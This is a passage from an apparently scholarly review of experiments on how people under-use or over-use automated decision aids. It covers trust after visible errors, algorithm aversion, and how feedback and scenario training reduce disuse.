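If people give every aid about the same modest weight, they will come closest to ideal use with a poor one. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found this pattern with aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. The two better aids improved performance and the 60 percent aid did not, yet participants used the 60 percent aid almost ideally and the others very inefficiently. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis from Flinders University, explains that as an aid becomes less informative, the best policy approaches ignoring it. People who were inclined to disregard advice therefore came close to the best policy with the 60 percent aid without adapting to it.

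*Leaving money on the table* tested the idea and a second prediction, that people would fall further short when the task was harder. The reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task varied across groups of its 127 participants. Every group fell short of the ideal, and the shortfall was greatest with the most reliable aid and with the most difficult task. The experimenters judged the loss of accuracy substantial and attributed it to people's failure to rely more on the aid as it improved or as their own task became harder.

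An invented example shows how many errors under-using an aid can add. An observer with a *d′* of 2 shifts the threshold by 0.25, however reliable the aid is. With a 60 percent reliable aid, the observer errs on 15 percent of trials, almost exactly the ideal rate. With a 75 percent aid, the error rate is 14 percent against an ideal of 13, and with a 90 percent aid it is 12 percent against an ideal of 7. If the task is harder, so that *d′* is only 1, the same shift with the 90 percent aid produces errors on 24 percent of trials against an ideal of 10, so under-use adds more errors when the observer needs more help.

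People can gain more from an aid on a harder task and still fall further short of what it could have given them, because a harder task leaves more room for help. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* found that automation improved efficiency more on difficult trials in one experiment, where each type of aid had its own block. The effect was less apparent when different types of aid were mixed. This study compared aided participants with their own unaided performance, whereas *Leaving money on the table* compared them with an ideal user, so the findings don't necessarily conflict.

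The shortfall may be larger in realistic work. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) found aided performance far below both the ideal and the levels found in earlier experiments with abstract images. Baggage screeners, like operators in the soldier task, search a cluttered scene for one object, so the dot experiments may, if anything, underestimate how much of the aid's help students with the best detector left unused.

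### A weak aid that did harm

Real over-reliance can still occur, and *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) reports a possible case. In the experiment, 80 students in Tel Aviv inspected pictures of bars that represented intact or faulty products. Working alone, the students had an average *d′* of 1.79. Half then worked with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time (*d′* = 2.6), and half with one that was right 70 percent of the time (*d′* = 1.05). The aid's advice appeared one second after each picture, before most students would have answered.

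Students again relied too little on the better aid. Those who received no feedback during the main session moved their threshold by 0.8 after a red "sort out" signal and 0.6 after a green "pass", when the ideal shift was about 1.2. Their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, not significantly better than when they worked alone and well below the aid's own. Feedback after each decision raised it to 2.48, still slightly less than they would have achieved by copying the aid.

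With the weaker aid, joint sensitivity fell to about 1.6, significantly worse than the students managed alone. Wiczorek and Meyer regard this as misuse and argue that the students should have ignored the aid, but it is not clear that the aid influenced them too much. If the aid's mistakes were unrelated to the students', an ideal user would have moved the threshold by 0.47 and reduced errors from about 19 to 16 percent. Students without feedback moved it by 0.5 after red and 0.2 after green, somewhat less than the ideal on average. A steady shift of that size should have helped them a little.

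Something else must have gone wrong, and outright deference could explain it. A student who copied the weaker aid on about a quarter of the trials, chosen regardless of the picture, and ignored it on the rest would make errors on about 21 percent of trials, the rate that corresponds to a sensitivity of 1.6. The average shift would also be similar to that of the students without feedback. Tiredness could also be the cause, because the session with the aid had 200 trials and the one without it had only 60. If the cause was deference, the students followed the aid on the wrong occasions, and telling them to rely on it less would address only part of the problem.

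### Misjudgement, reluctance, or poor combination

Under-use of this kind has a third explanation, which does not fit neatly under either appraisal errors or intent errors. A participant in the dot experiments could know that the aid was right 93 percent of the time and more accurate than they were, and want to score well, yet have no idea how much its answer should change a doubtful impression. Working that out exactly requires some sense of one's own accuracy as well as the aid's, and a way to combine the two on each trial. Reminding participants of the error totals or urging them to be less proud would not solve this problem.

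Under-reliance may also have little to do with machines. In signal detection research, "sluggish beta" is a general tendency to adjust one's threshold too little when targets become more common or one kind of error becomes more heavily penalized. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* compared people's thresholds with those of an ideal observer when one type of stimulus was more frequent than the other, in a task with no automated aid. The thresholds were further from the ideal when the images were fainter, much as people made poorer use of an aid when the task was hard.

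Some evidence on the other side comes from *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, which reports that pairs of human collaborators combined their judgements much more efficiently than people did with an aid. That could reflect a reluctance specific to machines, but human partners can also tell each other how sure they are, and an aid's one-word verdict doesn't include that information. The ratings in the dot experiments should have made up for this but did not, perhaps because a number such as 2.14 means less to people than a colleague's "I'm certain".

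Wiczorek and Meyer looked for misjudgement directly by asking students to rate their confidence in their own decisions and their trust in the aid on five-point scales. Confidence averaged 3.48 and trust in the better aid 3.35, even though that aid was much better at the task than they were. This looks like an appraisal error, although the two ratings may not measure quite the same thing. Yet more confident students did not use the aid less, as they should have if overconfidence were the cause of under-use. Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its green signals, but the relationship was modest (*r* = .31).

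Wiczorek and Meyer had expected overconfidence to explain disuse but gave it up as the main explanation. They suggest instead that people who receive an assistant feel they should take its advice some of the time and also contribute something themselves, regardless of whether they or the assistant are better at the task. That would explain why students used the weak aid at all and why they relied too little on the strong one. If they are right, an operator may keep contributing unhelpfully until someone makes clear which decisions the machine should make. This remains a conjecture because the experiment did not vary who was responsible for the decision.

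## Errors the operator can see, and aids that make none

An operator can know roughly how many mistakes an aid makes and still give some of them far more weight than others. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that the mistakes an operator can plainly see damage trust the most, and that a single one can outweigh a good record. This would explain why students who trusted the contrast detector at first often came to reject it. It also implies that operators should show little resistance to an aid that makes no mistakes, and several experimenters have built such aids.

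### Trust before and after the first mistakes

The three studies in the 2003 paper all used Cameron University students and the Fort Sill slides. Before working with the aid, students considered it trustworthy and reliable, which is consistent with the low error counts predicted in the earlier experiments. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, a review of open problems in human-machine trust, adds that this early trust led to misuse when the aid was worse than the students' own judgement. After seeing the aid make errors, students distrusted even reliable aids.

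Some loss of trust is reasonable. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that people trusted automation more after it succeeded and less after it failed, and that a failure lowered trust by more than a success raised it. This looks like a bias, but a careful observer would do the same with an aid believed to be good. Suppose a student estimates the aid's accuracy as *m* and gives that estimate as much weight as *n* slides of experience. One more slide then changes the estimate as follows:

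after a correct answer, a rise of (1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1)

after an error, a fall of *m*/(*n* + 1)

If a student expects the detector to be right with probability *m*, an error should lower that expectation *m*/(1 − *m*) times as much as a correct answer would raise it. For a student who expects the detector to be right 93 percent of the time, one error should therefore cancel the effect of about 13 correct answers.

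Sensible learning of this kind cannot explain everything the students did. They had expected the detector to be 93 percent accurate and a human aid to be 77 percent accurate. If both then proved right on 85 percent of slides, a sensible student would lower the estimate for the detector towards 85 percent and raise the one for the human aid towards 85 percent, but would never rank the detector lower. Yet participants in the coupon experiments rejected the detector more often than they rejected a human aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also cites evidence that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect aids. Someone who starts with too high an estimate and learns sensibly should, on average, stop at the true figure. The students may have overreacted to the detector's errors, or the errors they noticed may have been a misleading sample of its work.

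### How one obvious mistake could outweigh a good record

The proposed mechanism starts with an easy slide, in which the soldier stands in the open. The student sees him at once, but the detector displays "absent". The student knows that the detector was wrong and may reason that a machine that misses such an obvious target must be hopeless at finding a well-hidden one. That inference is unsafe, because slides that are hard for a person may not be hard for a routine that looks for contrasts.

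The invented participant from the coupon example, who made 60 errors on 200 slides while the detector made 30, shows how misleading the easy slides can be. Suppose 80 slides were so easy that the participant was never wrong, the participant guessed on the other 120, and the detector was right on 85 percent of each kind.

| Slides | Participant's errors | Detector's errors | Only the participant right | Only the detector right |
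|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80 easy | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 120 hard | 60 | 18 | 9 | 51 |
| All 200 | 60 | 30 | 21 | 51 |

Without feedback, the participant can tell which answer was right only in the 12 disagreements on easy slides, and the detector is wrong in all of them. The detector is right in 51 of the 60 disagreements on hard slides, but the participant cannot tell when this happens. Even an honest and attentive participant would therefore clearly remember 12 detector errors and no case where the detector was right and they were wrong.

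The participant could still reach the right conclusion from this evidence. The detector failed on 12 of the 80 slides the participant could check, or 15 percent. If it does about as well on the others, it will be right far more often than someone who is guessing. To see this, the participant has to compare the detector's accuracy with their own on the slides where they saw nothing clearly, but the memorable comparisons all come from the slides they could check.

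The timing of an error also seems to matter. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a dissertation, found that people trusted an aid less and thought it less reliable when its errors were more recent. An error near the end of a session could therefore affect the reward decision more than the same error at the start. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that people also partly forgive an error that does no harm. In the coupon experiments, the participant had already answered when the detector made an error, so the error did no harm at the time and the students' distrust was not a reaction to damage.

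Operators do not always lose trust in a machine that fails often. In the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, where participants also had manual tasks, the automated monitor was correct 87.5 percent of the time for some participants and only 56.25 percent for others. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, both groups relied on it too much as long as its reliability stayed constant. A busy operator notices a missed fault only by checking the display, so many failures may have gone unnoticed. But Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman found in 1997 that more conspicuous failure signals made no difference. An error that is easy to see may do little harm to trust if the operator is busy with something else, whereas participants in the slide task had nothing else to look at.

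### A running count in place of the aid's answers

The second of the 2003 studies fits this mechanism well. Students relied on the detector appropriately only when they received continuous feedback on its performance and their own but could not see its individual answers. They then knew how their performance compared with the detector's, but never saw it answer "absent" when a soldier was in plain view.

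*Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes the same result a little differently, reporting that continuous feedback eliminated disuse "even without the exact decision of the automated aid being revealed". If obvious errors cause distrust, hiding the aid's decisions helped to eliminate disuse, whereas "even without" suggests that it was an obstacle.

Another possible explanation is that seeing the detector's individual answers diluted the running count, even if obvious errors had no special force. Students who saw only the count had one piece of evidence about the detector, and it was the right one. Those who also saw the answers had 200 impressions to weigh against the count. Hiding the answers on easy slides only could separate the two explanations. Students should then rely on a good detector if obvious errors are the cause, but should remain partly distracted if individual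 answers of any kind have this effect.

Hiding the answers is also of limited practical use. It suits operators who are deciding whether to hand over a whole batch of work, such as a set of photographs to be screened overnight. But a gunner who queries a vehicle needs the verdict on that vehicle, and will see it even when it is absurd. Operators of alarms are in the same position. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness made people less inclined to ignore it after false alarms. That approach leaves the errors visible but also gives operators the alarm's record.

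### Explaining why the aid might err

The third study tried a different remedy, telling students why the detector might make mistakes. One reason might be that a shadow or a tree stump can have a human outline. A student who knows this can see an absurd answer as a specific weakness rather than a sign that the machine is broken.

The explanation raised trust and reliance equally for good and bad detectors. Students whose detector outperformed them were less prone to disuse, but those whose detector did worse than they did became prone to misuse. Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledged that the added trust was sometimes unwarranted.

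This is what one would expect of an explanation that gives reasons for errors but not their frequency. Imagine that half of a group have a detector better than themselves and half a worse one, and that a share *x* of each half choose the detector. The share of the whole group who choose correctly is

½*x* + ½(1 − *x*) = ½

The result is one half for any value of *x*, so an explanation that raises *x* from 20 to 80 percent in both halves changes who makes the mistake without reducing the number of mistakes. Such an explanation would help if nearly every operator had a superior aid, but someone would first have to establish that they did, and could then give operators the figures instead.

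*Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a review of earlier experiments, reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI advice but reduce it when checking the advice is easy compared with doing the task alone. Checking is not easy in the slide task because the photograph has gone by the time the verdict appears, so a student who knows that stumps can fool the detector cannot look again for one. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that showing people more about how an aid worked helped them use it accurately, while information about the aid's confidence did not. A general account of possible faults, given once, may make people more forgiving of errors without helping them tell which answers are wrong.

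### Trust in the machine and confidence in oneself

Whether distrust leads to disuse depends on the operator's alternative. In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control at the end of each session. They tended to use the automation when trust exceeded self-confidence and manual control when it did not.

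The rule helps explain why an obvious error might reduce reliance on the detector so much in the slide task. A student who sees a soldier the detector missed trusts the detector less and may become more confident in their own eyesight, and both changes push towards self-reliance. A detector error on a slide where the student was guessing could affect only trust, and only if somebody pointed it out.

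A route-planning experiment by de Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) is consistent with this account. As *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) describes it, participants planned ten routes by hand and ten with automation, then chose a method for each of six more. They preferred to work by hand when all else was equal. When the automated planner made more errors, they rated it as less trustworthy, chose it less often and wagered less on its routes. The wagers are useful because they measure how much participants would risk on the automation, which a five-point rating does not. The preference for manual planning is distinct from the response to errors, since it was present before the additional errors had any effect.

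More recent work supports the comparison between trust and self-confidence, with some qualifications. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran one experiment in a simulated warehouse and two in which participants detected hostile ships. People used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the warehouse task harder did not increase use, but it did not lower self-confidence either, so the comparison would not have predicted a change. In the ship task, use differed between the easiest and hardest levels and also depended partly on how hard people felt the work was.

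It is not always clear whether the ratings influenced behaviour or the behaviour influenced the ratings. Lee and Moray collected their ratings after each session, as Patton did in one of the ship experiments, so participants may have rated a machine highly partly because they had just spent a session relying on it. Sheridan had suggested in 1989 that people want to trust what they depend on. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* also mentions newer findings that more self-confident people adjusted their trust better to what the automation could do. Misplaced self-confidence leads to disuse, but people who are good at the task may be better at noticing when the machine is also good at it.

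### People who had watched a forecasting model err

The slide experiments leave open whether obvious errors get too much weight or whether the participants never found out about the detector's successes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used tasks in which participants could learn about both a model's errors and its successes. In one task, participants forecast how well applicants to a business school would do there, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Some participants saw the model's forecasts beside the true outcomes, some made their own forecasts and learned how accurate they were, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether a bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

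People who had seen the model perform were less willing to stake the bonus on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The sampling problem in the table cannot account for that, because these people had seen the model's advantage as well as its errors. Unequal weighting looks like a much better explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a person when both had made the same mistake.

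Unlike soldier detection, numerical forecasting almost never produces an exactly right answer, and this difference may matter. Anyone who watches a forecasting model will see it miss nearly every time, if only by a little, so a person who hopes to be exactly right now and then could think that using the model guarantees small errors. The detector in the slide task was completely right on most slides, which should have made it easier to accept.

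One experiment is evidence against the idea that people judge a machine's errors more harshly because they expect it to be nearly perfect. In *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, Ross (2008) had participants watch video from robot vehicles searching an office building for terrorists, bombs and injured civilians. Participants received recommendations from two teammates, which they believed to be human or robotic. After a teammate made an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendations if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot.

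The results may differ partly because Ross measured agreement shortly after the error, whereas the coupon and forecasting experiments asked for a single choice at the end. People may also see an absurd answer from a person as a sign of inattention, which is likely to recur, but the same answer from a robot as a sign of an isolated technical limit. Either way, the evidence that people judge machines more harshly than humans for errors is weaker than the evidence that visible errors reduce reliance. Ross also found that a poor teammate changed how people saw and used a better one beside it, so operators may distrust an aid for errors it did not make.

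### Aids that never err

If visible errors were the main cause of disuse, operators should seldom under-use an aid that makes no errors. But an aid that is always right can still appear to err. We can now assume, as in signal detection theory, that the impressions of the participant who errs on 30 percent of slides vary continuously from clear to doubtful. If they feel highly confident about the 76 slides out of 200 that leave the strongest impression, they will be right on about 63 and wrong on about 13. On each of those 13, a perfect detector will contradict a judgment the participant is sure of. A participant who gets no feedback could therefore remember as many "obvious" errors from a perfect aid as from one that was right 85 percent of the time.

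Batka, Beadles and Dzindolet (2003) gave participants an aid that made no errors. The result usually cited from their experiment is 87 percent disagreement, which more plausibly means that 87 percent of participants disagreed with the aid at least once than that participants disagreed with it on 87 percent of slides. Every disagreement with a perfect aid is an error, so disagreeing on 87 percent of slides would have made participants right only 13 percent of the time. With two possible answers, guessing would have made them right 50 percent of the time.

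On that reading the figure is much less alarming than it sounds. Suppose that participants overrule a perfect aid with the same small probability *q* on each of 200 slides. The share who do so at least once is

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁰⁰

This reaches 87 percent when *q* is about 1 percent, or two slides in a session. In that case, few people would be handing over their judgement completely, but they could still be relying on the aid for almost every slide.

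The Army Research Laboratory's *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019) describes an experiment with the University of California, Santa Barbara, in which people departed further from flawless advice. They played an online game modelled on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with the others or betray them. An AI recommended a move in every round. Some versions always recommended the best move, and others were designed to make mistakes. Some required players to enter information about the game, and some gave reasons for their advice.

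Two thirds of the players' decisions disagreed with the AI, regardless of how many errors it made. The headline refers to most people, but this figure counts decisions, only some of which involved flawless advice. Players had to open the advice themselves. A player who never opened it would disagree with the AI whenever their own plan differed, however accurate the AI was. The steady rate of disagreement therefore suggests that players neglected the advice more than they rejected it. Visible errors cannot explain why people fail to consult advice at all.

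Overconfidence is a more plausible explanation. Players who rated themselves as more familiar with the game used the AI less, even after the researchers controlled for its accuracy, and they performed significantly worse than players who claimed less knowledge. This is an appraisal error in Beck and colleagues' sense, in which the players misjudged themselves. The least competent players were also the most likely to say afterwards that they trusted the AI, so anyone relying on a trust questionnaire would have taken them for its keenest users, even though they were neglecting it.

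Some versions of the AI gave reasons for their advice, but this did not help. When the AI did so, players who claimed high familiarity with the game became less aware of what was happening in it and did not agree with the advice any more than before. In the third of the 2003 studies, by contrast, an explanation made students rely on even a poor aid. That explanation covered why the detector might make errors, while the AI's reasons supported a particular move. Such reasons may have little effect on players who already think they know the game.

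Soldiers with real weapons responded to how reliable their aid was. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 military police soldiers fired live rounds at friendly and threat targets while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Their rifles carried an identification system that was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Its reliability affected how many friendly targets they engaged, so they cannot have ignored it. Reliability had no significant effect on how many threats they missed, and using the system did not slow them down enough to matter in practice. With so few soldiers, the lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that reliability made no difference to missed threats, and a benefit from a perfect aid does not show that anyone followed it every time.

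Cornelius compared people making simulated combat firing decisions with and without advice from an error-free machine. The aided group made fewer errors, so they did rely on the machine to some extent. They did not rely on it completely, because they still made some errors, and always following its advice would have prevented them.

Participants with the machine answered faster than those without it when they decided correctly, but more slowly when they decided wrongly. Cornelius interpreted these response times using the distinction between System 1, which is quick, automatic thinking, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Accepting the machine's advice was apparently quick and easy, while going against it took thought, so it is unlikely that most of the remaining errors were careless slips of the hand.

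An intent error requires participants to know they are choosing the worse option, and the delay does not show that they knew this. Someone who believes the machine has made a mistake will also hesitate before overruling it. The scenes that produced wrong decisions may also have been harder to read, although difficulty alone should have slowed the unaided group too. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to record what participants believed about the machine when they overruled it.

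### Whether higher stakes would help

Cornelius also varied the reward for correct decisions, so that participants could earn 0, 3 or 6 credit points. Dzindolet and colleagues had called for this kind of experiment in the 2001 framework. It bears on their two predictions, that larger rewards would reduce disuse and that people with more at stake rely less on an aid.

The second prediction, that stakes reduce reliance, came from Shepperd's expectancy value theory, which holds that people's effort in a group depends on whether they think their contribution is needed, whether success will bring a reward, and whether the reward is worth the trouble. In one of Shepperd's experiments, groups competed to produce the most ideas. Members worked less hard when success brought a 1 in 200 chance of a prize than when it brought a 7 in 10 chance. Dzindolet and colleagues treated the operator and the aid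 as such a group, and thought misuse might not exist among people as motivated as soldiers in combat.

The two predictions need not conflict when participants choose after all the work is over, as they did in the coupon experiments. The predictions do conflict when the operator is still working and the aid is error-free, because overruling it can only produce mistakes. If higher stakes made participants rely more on their own efforts, those with the aid should have made more errors as the credit points increased, but if higher stakes made them choose the better source, they should have made fewer. The credit points had no statistically significant effect in any of the analyses.

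The likely cause of the errors affects how one reads this result. Suppose that deciding for oneself is worth *v* to a participant who knows that the machine is infallible, that a correct decision earns *R*, and that the participant is right with probability *p* when working alone. The participant will overrule the machine only if

*v* > *R*(1 − *p*)

With no points on offer, the right-hand side is zero, and even a slight preference for making one's own decisions is enough to cause an error. With 6 points, the right-hand side is twice as large as with 3. If a mild preference caused the errors, they should have become rarer as the points increased, with a clear drop once any points were at stake. A participant who wrongly thinks the machine has erred has no such reason to change, because a higher reward makes correcting the machine seem more important. The lack of an effect therefore fits better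 with misjudgement, or with a preference too strong for a few credit points to overcome, than with a weak action bias.

The unaided group had no machine to rely on, so higher stakes could only have encouraged them to try harder, yet their results showed no significant effect of the points either. This makes the aided group's result harder to interpret. The rewards may have been too small to motivate anyone, or extra effort may not have improved performance at this task. The two influences that Dzindolet and colleagues described could also have cancelled each other out in the aided group. Bartlett and McCarley's scheme of points won and lost also produced no credible improvement in how people used an imperfect aid. So far, there is little evidence that modest incentives correct disuse, though neither experiment imposed penalties close to those of combat.

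## Feedback and scenario training: separating the two kinds of error

The participants in Cornelius's study sometimes overruled an error-free machine, but their response times could not show whether they knew it was right. An earlier experiment, *Automation Usage Decisions* (2007), addressed this problem by changing what operators knew before they chose. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce gave some operators the two error counts, taught some how to reason about such a choice, and compared how many in each group still refused the better machine.

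### Eight groups and one choice

Operators completed 200 training trials of a target detection task alongside a machine. The machine was more accurate than the operator in some groups and less accurate in others. Some operators then learned how many errors they and the machine had made (performance feedback), and some received scenario training. Finally, each operator chose whether to rely on their own performance or the machine's.

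Combining these three differences gives eight groups. The only possible mistake was disuse in the four groups with the better machine and misuse in the four with the worse one. The choice was all or nothing, so nobody could make the mistake people made in the dot experiments, which was giving the machine's advice too little weight on individual trials.

Feedback addresses appraisal errors, because an operator who has seen both error totals no longer has to guess which is lower. Scenario training addresses intent errors. It took operators through the reasoning of an ideal decision maker, who already knows which option performs better and only has to act on that knowledge. In a task like this one, that means choosing the source with fewer errors and disregarding every other difference between the two. An operator who knows this rule can still misjudge which source has made fewer errors.

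Adults may need to practise even such a simple inference. A student in the coupon experiments who felt obliged to stand by their own work was thinking about what they deserved, and the error counts are irrelevant to that. Following someone else's reasoning about a similar choice could lead the student to ask which option is more likely to succeed.

### How far disuse fell

Among operators with the better machine, the two interventions together cut disuse by about two thirds.

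| Feedback | Scenario training | Operators who refused the better machine |
|---|---|---:|
| No | No | 84% |
| Yes | No | 55% |
| Yes | Yes | 29% |

Feedback lowered disuse by 29 percentage points, and adding scenario training lowered it by another 26. With both, 29 percent of operators still refused the better machine. The simplest interpretation is that the original disuse came in roughly equal parts from misjudgement, reluctance that training could overcome, and something that neither feedback nor training removed.

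Whether feedback or scenario training had the larger effect depends on the measure. Feedback changed the choice of 29 of 84 potential refusers (35 percent), and scenario training changed the choice of 26 of the remaining 55 (47 percent). Feedback therefore changed slightly more choices, but scenario training changed a larger share. Feedback also reduced the odds of refusal more, dividing them by 4.3, compared with 3.0 for scenario training.

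Chance also limits such a comparison. With 30 people in each group, for example, plausible effects (within two standard errors) would range from about 6 to 52 points for feedback and from about 1 to 51 points for scenario training. The overall fall from 84 to 29 percent would still be about five standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. But an experimenter would need nearly 6,000 people in each group to distinguish a 29-point effect from a 26-point one.

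The share of people who chose themselves after seeing the scores also varied between experiments. It was 55 percent in the 2007 experiment but, after similar feedback, 81 percent in the coupon experiments and 67 percent in the replication by Moes and colleagues. If disuse after feedback had been 81 percent in 2007, the same subtraction would have given feedback an effect of only 3 points. The experiments used different samples, so they don't show why feedback was more persuasive in 2007.

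### When one operator makes both errors

The subtraction would give exact shares of appraisal and intent errors if every refuser had only one reason for refusing. But someone can overrate their own performance and also dislike depending on a machine. Feedback corrects the overrating but not the dislike, so that person still refuses and the disuse rate doesn't change.

An example with 100 operators shows how much this can matter. It assumes that everyone believes the feedback, that anyone who ranks themselves above the machine chooses themselves, and that reluctant operators refuse even a machine they know is better. With feedback, 55 refuse the machine, so 55 are reluctant and 45 are willing. Without feedback, only 16 choose it, so only 16 of the 45 willing operators, or 36 percent, ranked it first. If reluctant operators judged the scores equally well, 36 percent of them, or about 20 of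 the 55, also ranked it first.

| Operator's ranking before feedback | Willing to use a better machine? | Operators | Choice without feedback | Choice with feedback |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Machine first | Yes | 16 | Machine | Machine |
| Self first | Yes | 29 | Self | Machine |
| Machine first | No | 20 | Self | Self |
| Self first | No | 35 | Self | Self |

In this example, 64 of the 84 refusals without feedback are appraisal errors, more than twice the 29 we get by subtracting the 55 refusals with feedback from the 84 without it. Only 20 are intent errors, because Beck and colleagues count a refusal as an intent error only if the operator knowingly chooses the worse option. Once everyone knows the scores, all 55 remaining refusals are intent errors. Feedback therefore reduces disuse, but intent errors rise from 20 to 55 because 35 people who would have refused anyway now know the scores.

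The split between 20 and 35 depends on reluctance and misjudgement being unrelated. They may well go together, since people who are proud of their eyesight have a motive both to overrate it and to rely on it. The disuse rates are compatible with any number of intent errors among the original refusals from 0 (if all 55 reluctant operators misjudged the scores before feedback) to 55 (if none of them did).

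Operators may also have disbelieved or misunderstood the feedback. If 15 operators in 100 still believed they were better, only 40 of the 55 refusals would be intent errors. Scenario training might even help with this problem, because an operator who has just followed the reasoning of somebody who accepts the scores may take their own scores more seriously. In that case, part of the 26-point fall would come from corrected beliefs rather than changed motives.

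The same doubt applies to the 29 percent who refused after both interventions. They could have had a strong wish to rely on themselves, never believed the totals, or found the training unconvincing. The most direct way to distinguish these cases would be to ask each operator, just before the choice, which source had made fewer errors and how sure they were. A wrong answer would indicate an appraisal error. A confident right answer followed by a refusal would be much stronger evidence of an intent error than the refusal alone.

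The order of subtraction also matters. If feedback comes first, the calculation attributes 29 points to it, but one could instead start with scenario training and then add feedback. That would require the disuse rate for scenario training alone, which the published abstract omits. The two orders would agree only if that rate were 58 percent, 26 points below the starting level.

There is good reason to expect a higher rate. In the example of 100 operators, suppose scenario training leaves beliefs unchanged and reduces the share of reluctant people from 55 to 29 percent. Without feedback, only the 36 percent who rank the machine first can benefit, so about 75 percent of operators would still refuse the machine. Scenario training would reduce disuse by 9 points, and feedback given afterwards would reduce it by another 46. The final result would be the same as if feedback had come first, but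 feedback would appear five times as important as scenario training.

The experiment gives better evidence that both causes exist than of how large each one is. Telling operators the totals reduced disuse, though it would have made little difference if reluctance were the only cause. But this feedback alone did not bring disuse close to zero, as it would have if misjudgement were the only cause and operators believed the totals.

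### Why each intervention needs the other

Feedback alone fails because showing operators a score does not determine whether they will use the machine. Patton argues that trust and dependence are too weakly related for either to stand in for the other, since trust is an attitude and dependence is a behaviour. This is a problem for calibrating trust, which Patton describes as the common idea in automation research that people will use a system at the best rate once their trust in it matches its reliability. The 55 percent figure illustrates the gap between trust and dependence, because some of those operators may have judged the machine accurately and still not wanted it to determine their result.

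Scenario training alone fails for a different reason. An operator who has resolved to rely on whichever performs better, themselves or the automation, will still rely on themselves if they wrongly believe they perform better. The training might even make them harder to persuade, because they can now defend that choice as rational.

Scenario training could also do harm when the machine is worse than the operator. An operator might overestimate a poor machine but still make the right choice because they prefer to rely on themselves. If the training removes that preference without correcting the estimate, the operator will choose the poor machine. This could happen to people who begin with high expectations of automation, as the Cameron University students did. An employer who wanted to use scenario training would therefore need reliable records of both the machine's performance and the operator's.

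Those records are easier to produce in a laboratory than at work. An operator who screens real images may never learn about a missed target, so a record of only known mistakes would leave out most of the misses. One solution is to insert test cases with known answers and have the operator and the machine judge them separately. The totals would then allow a fair comparison if the test cases resembled the ordinary ones.

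### Whether the training merely promoted the machine

An explanation of the fall from 55 to 29 percent that is less favorable to the training is that operators may have guessed what the experimenter wanted, because they heard about an ideal decision maker shortly before they had to decide. If they took the training as a recommendation to use automation, they could have switched to the machine without learning anything about how to choose.

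Disuse rates can't show whether scenario training taught operators to choose whichever performs better, themselves or the machine, or merely made them keener on machines, because either would lead them to accept a better machine. When the machine is worse, operators who have learned the rule and know the scores will refuse it, while those who have only become keener on machines will be more likely to accept it. The test is therefore whether scenario training raises misuse among operators who have received feedback.

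A preference for one source makes one kind of mistake more common and the other rarer. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) found this pattern among operators who knew the error counts. Those who could rely on themselves showed more disuse and less misuse than those whose alternative to the machine was another person. Promoting machines should reduce disuse and increase misuse, as explaining the detector's errors did in the 2003 studies.

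Promotion strong enough to account for the fall in disuse would also raise misuse noticeably. Suppose that, with feedback alone, 10 percent of operators chose the worse machine. Scenario training changed the choice of 47 percent of those who would otherwise have refused the better machine. If it had the same effect on the 90 percent who refused the worse one, misuse would rise to about 53 percent. The effect would probably be weaker, because operators with a worse machine have a sound reason to resist, but even half the effect would raise misuse to about 31 percent.

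A low misuse rate would not rule out every form of compliance. An operator may understand that the experimenter wants people to choose whichever scores higher, and comply without being convinced. That operator would accept the better machine and refuse the worse one, just like someone who had learned the rule. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could have someone else offer the choice a few weeks later, in a different task, without mentioning the training. An operator who was only complying should then go back to their own preference.

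For some purposes the difference is unimportant. An army that trains soldiers to weigh an identification device by its record mainly needs them to do so, whether or not they sincerely agree. But soldiers who obey because an experimenter is in the room may stop once the experimenter leaves, so the army would still need to know whether the effect lasts.

Two years after the experiment, Beck, McKinney and colleagues wrote that researchers had studied appraisal errors extensively but still knew little about the causes and prevention of intent errors. The imbalance is understandable because intent errors are harder to study. A researcher can study appraisal errors by varying how good the machine is and asking people what they think of it. For intent errors, the researcher first has to make sure that people know which option is better, and then find out why they don't take it.

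### Requiring people to use the aid first

Another way to change people's choices is to require them to use an aid before they are free to refuse it. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) tried this in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*. Operators gathered evidence about ship movements with the help of a machine learning aid. At first, they had to collect a large amount of evidence and use the aid. Afterwards, they could decide how much evidence to collect and when to turn the aid on.

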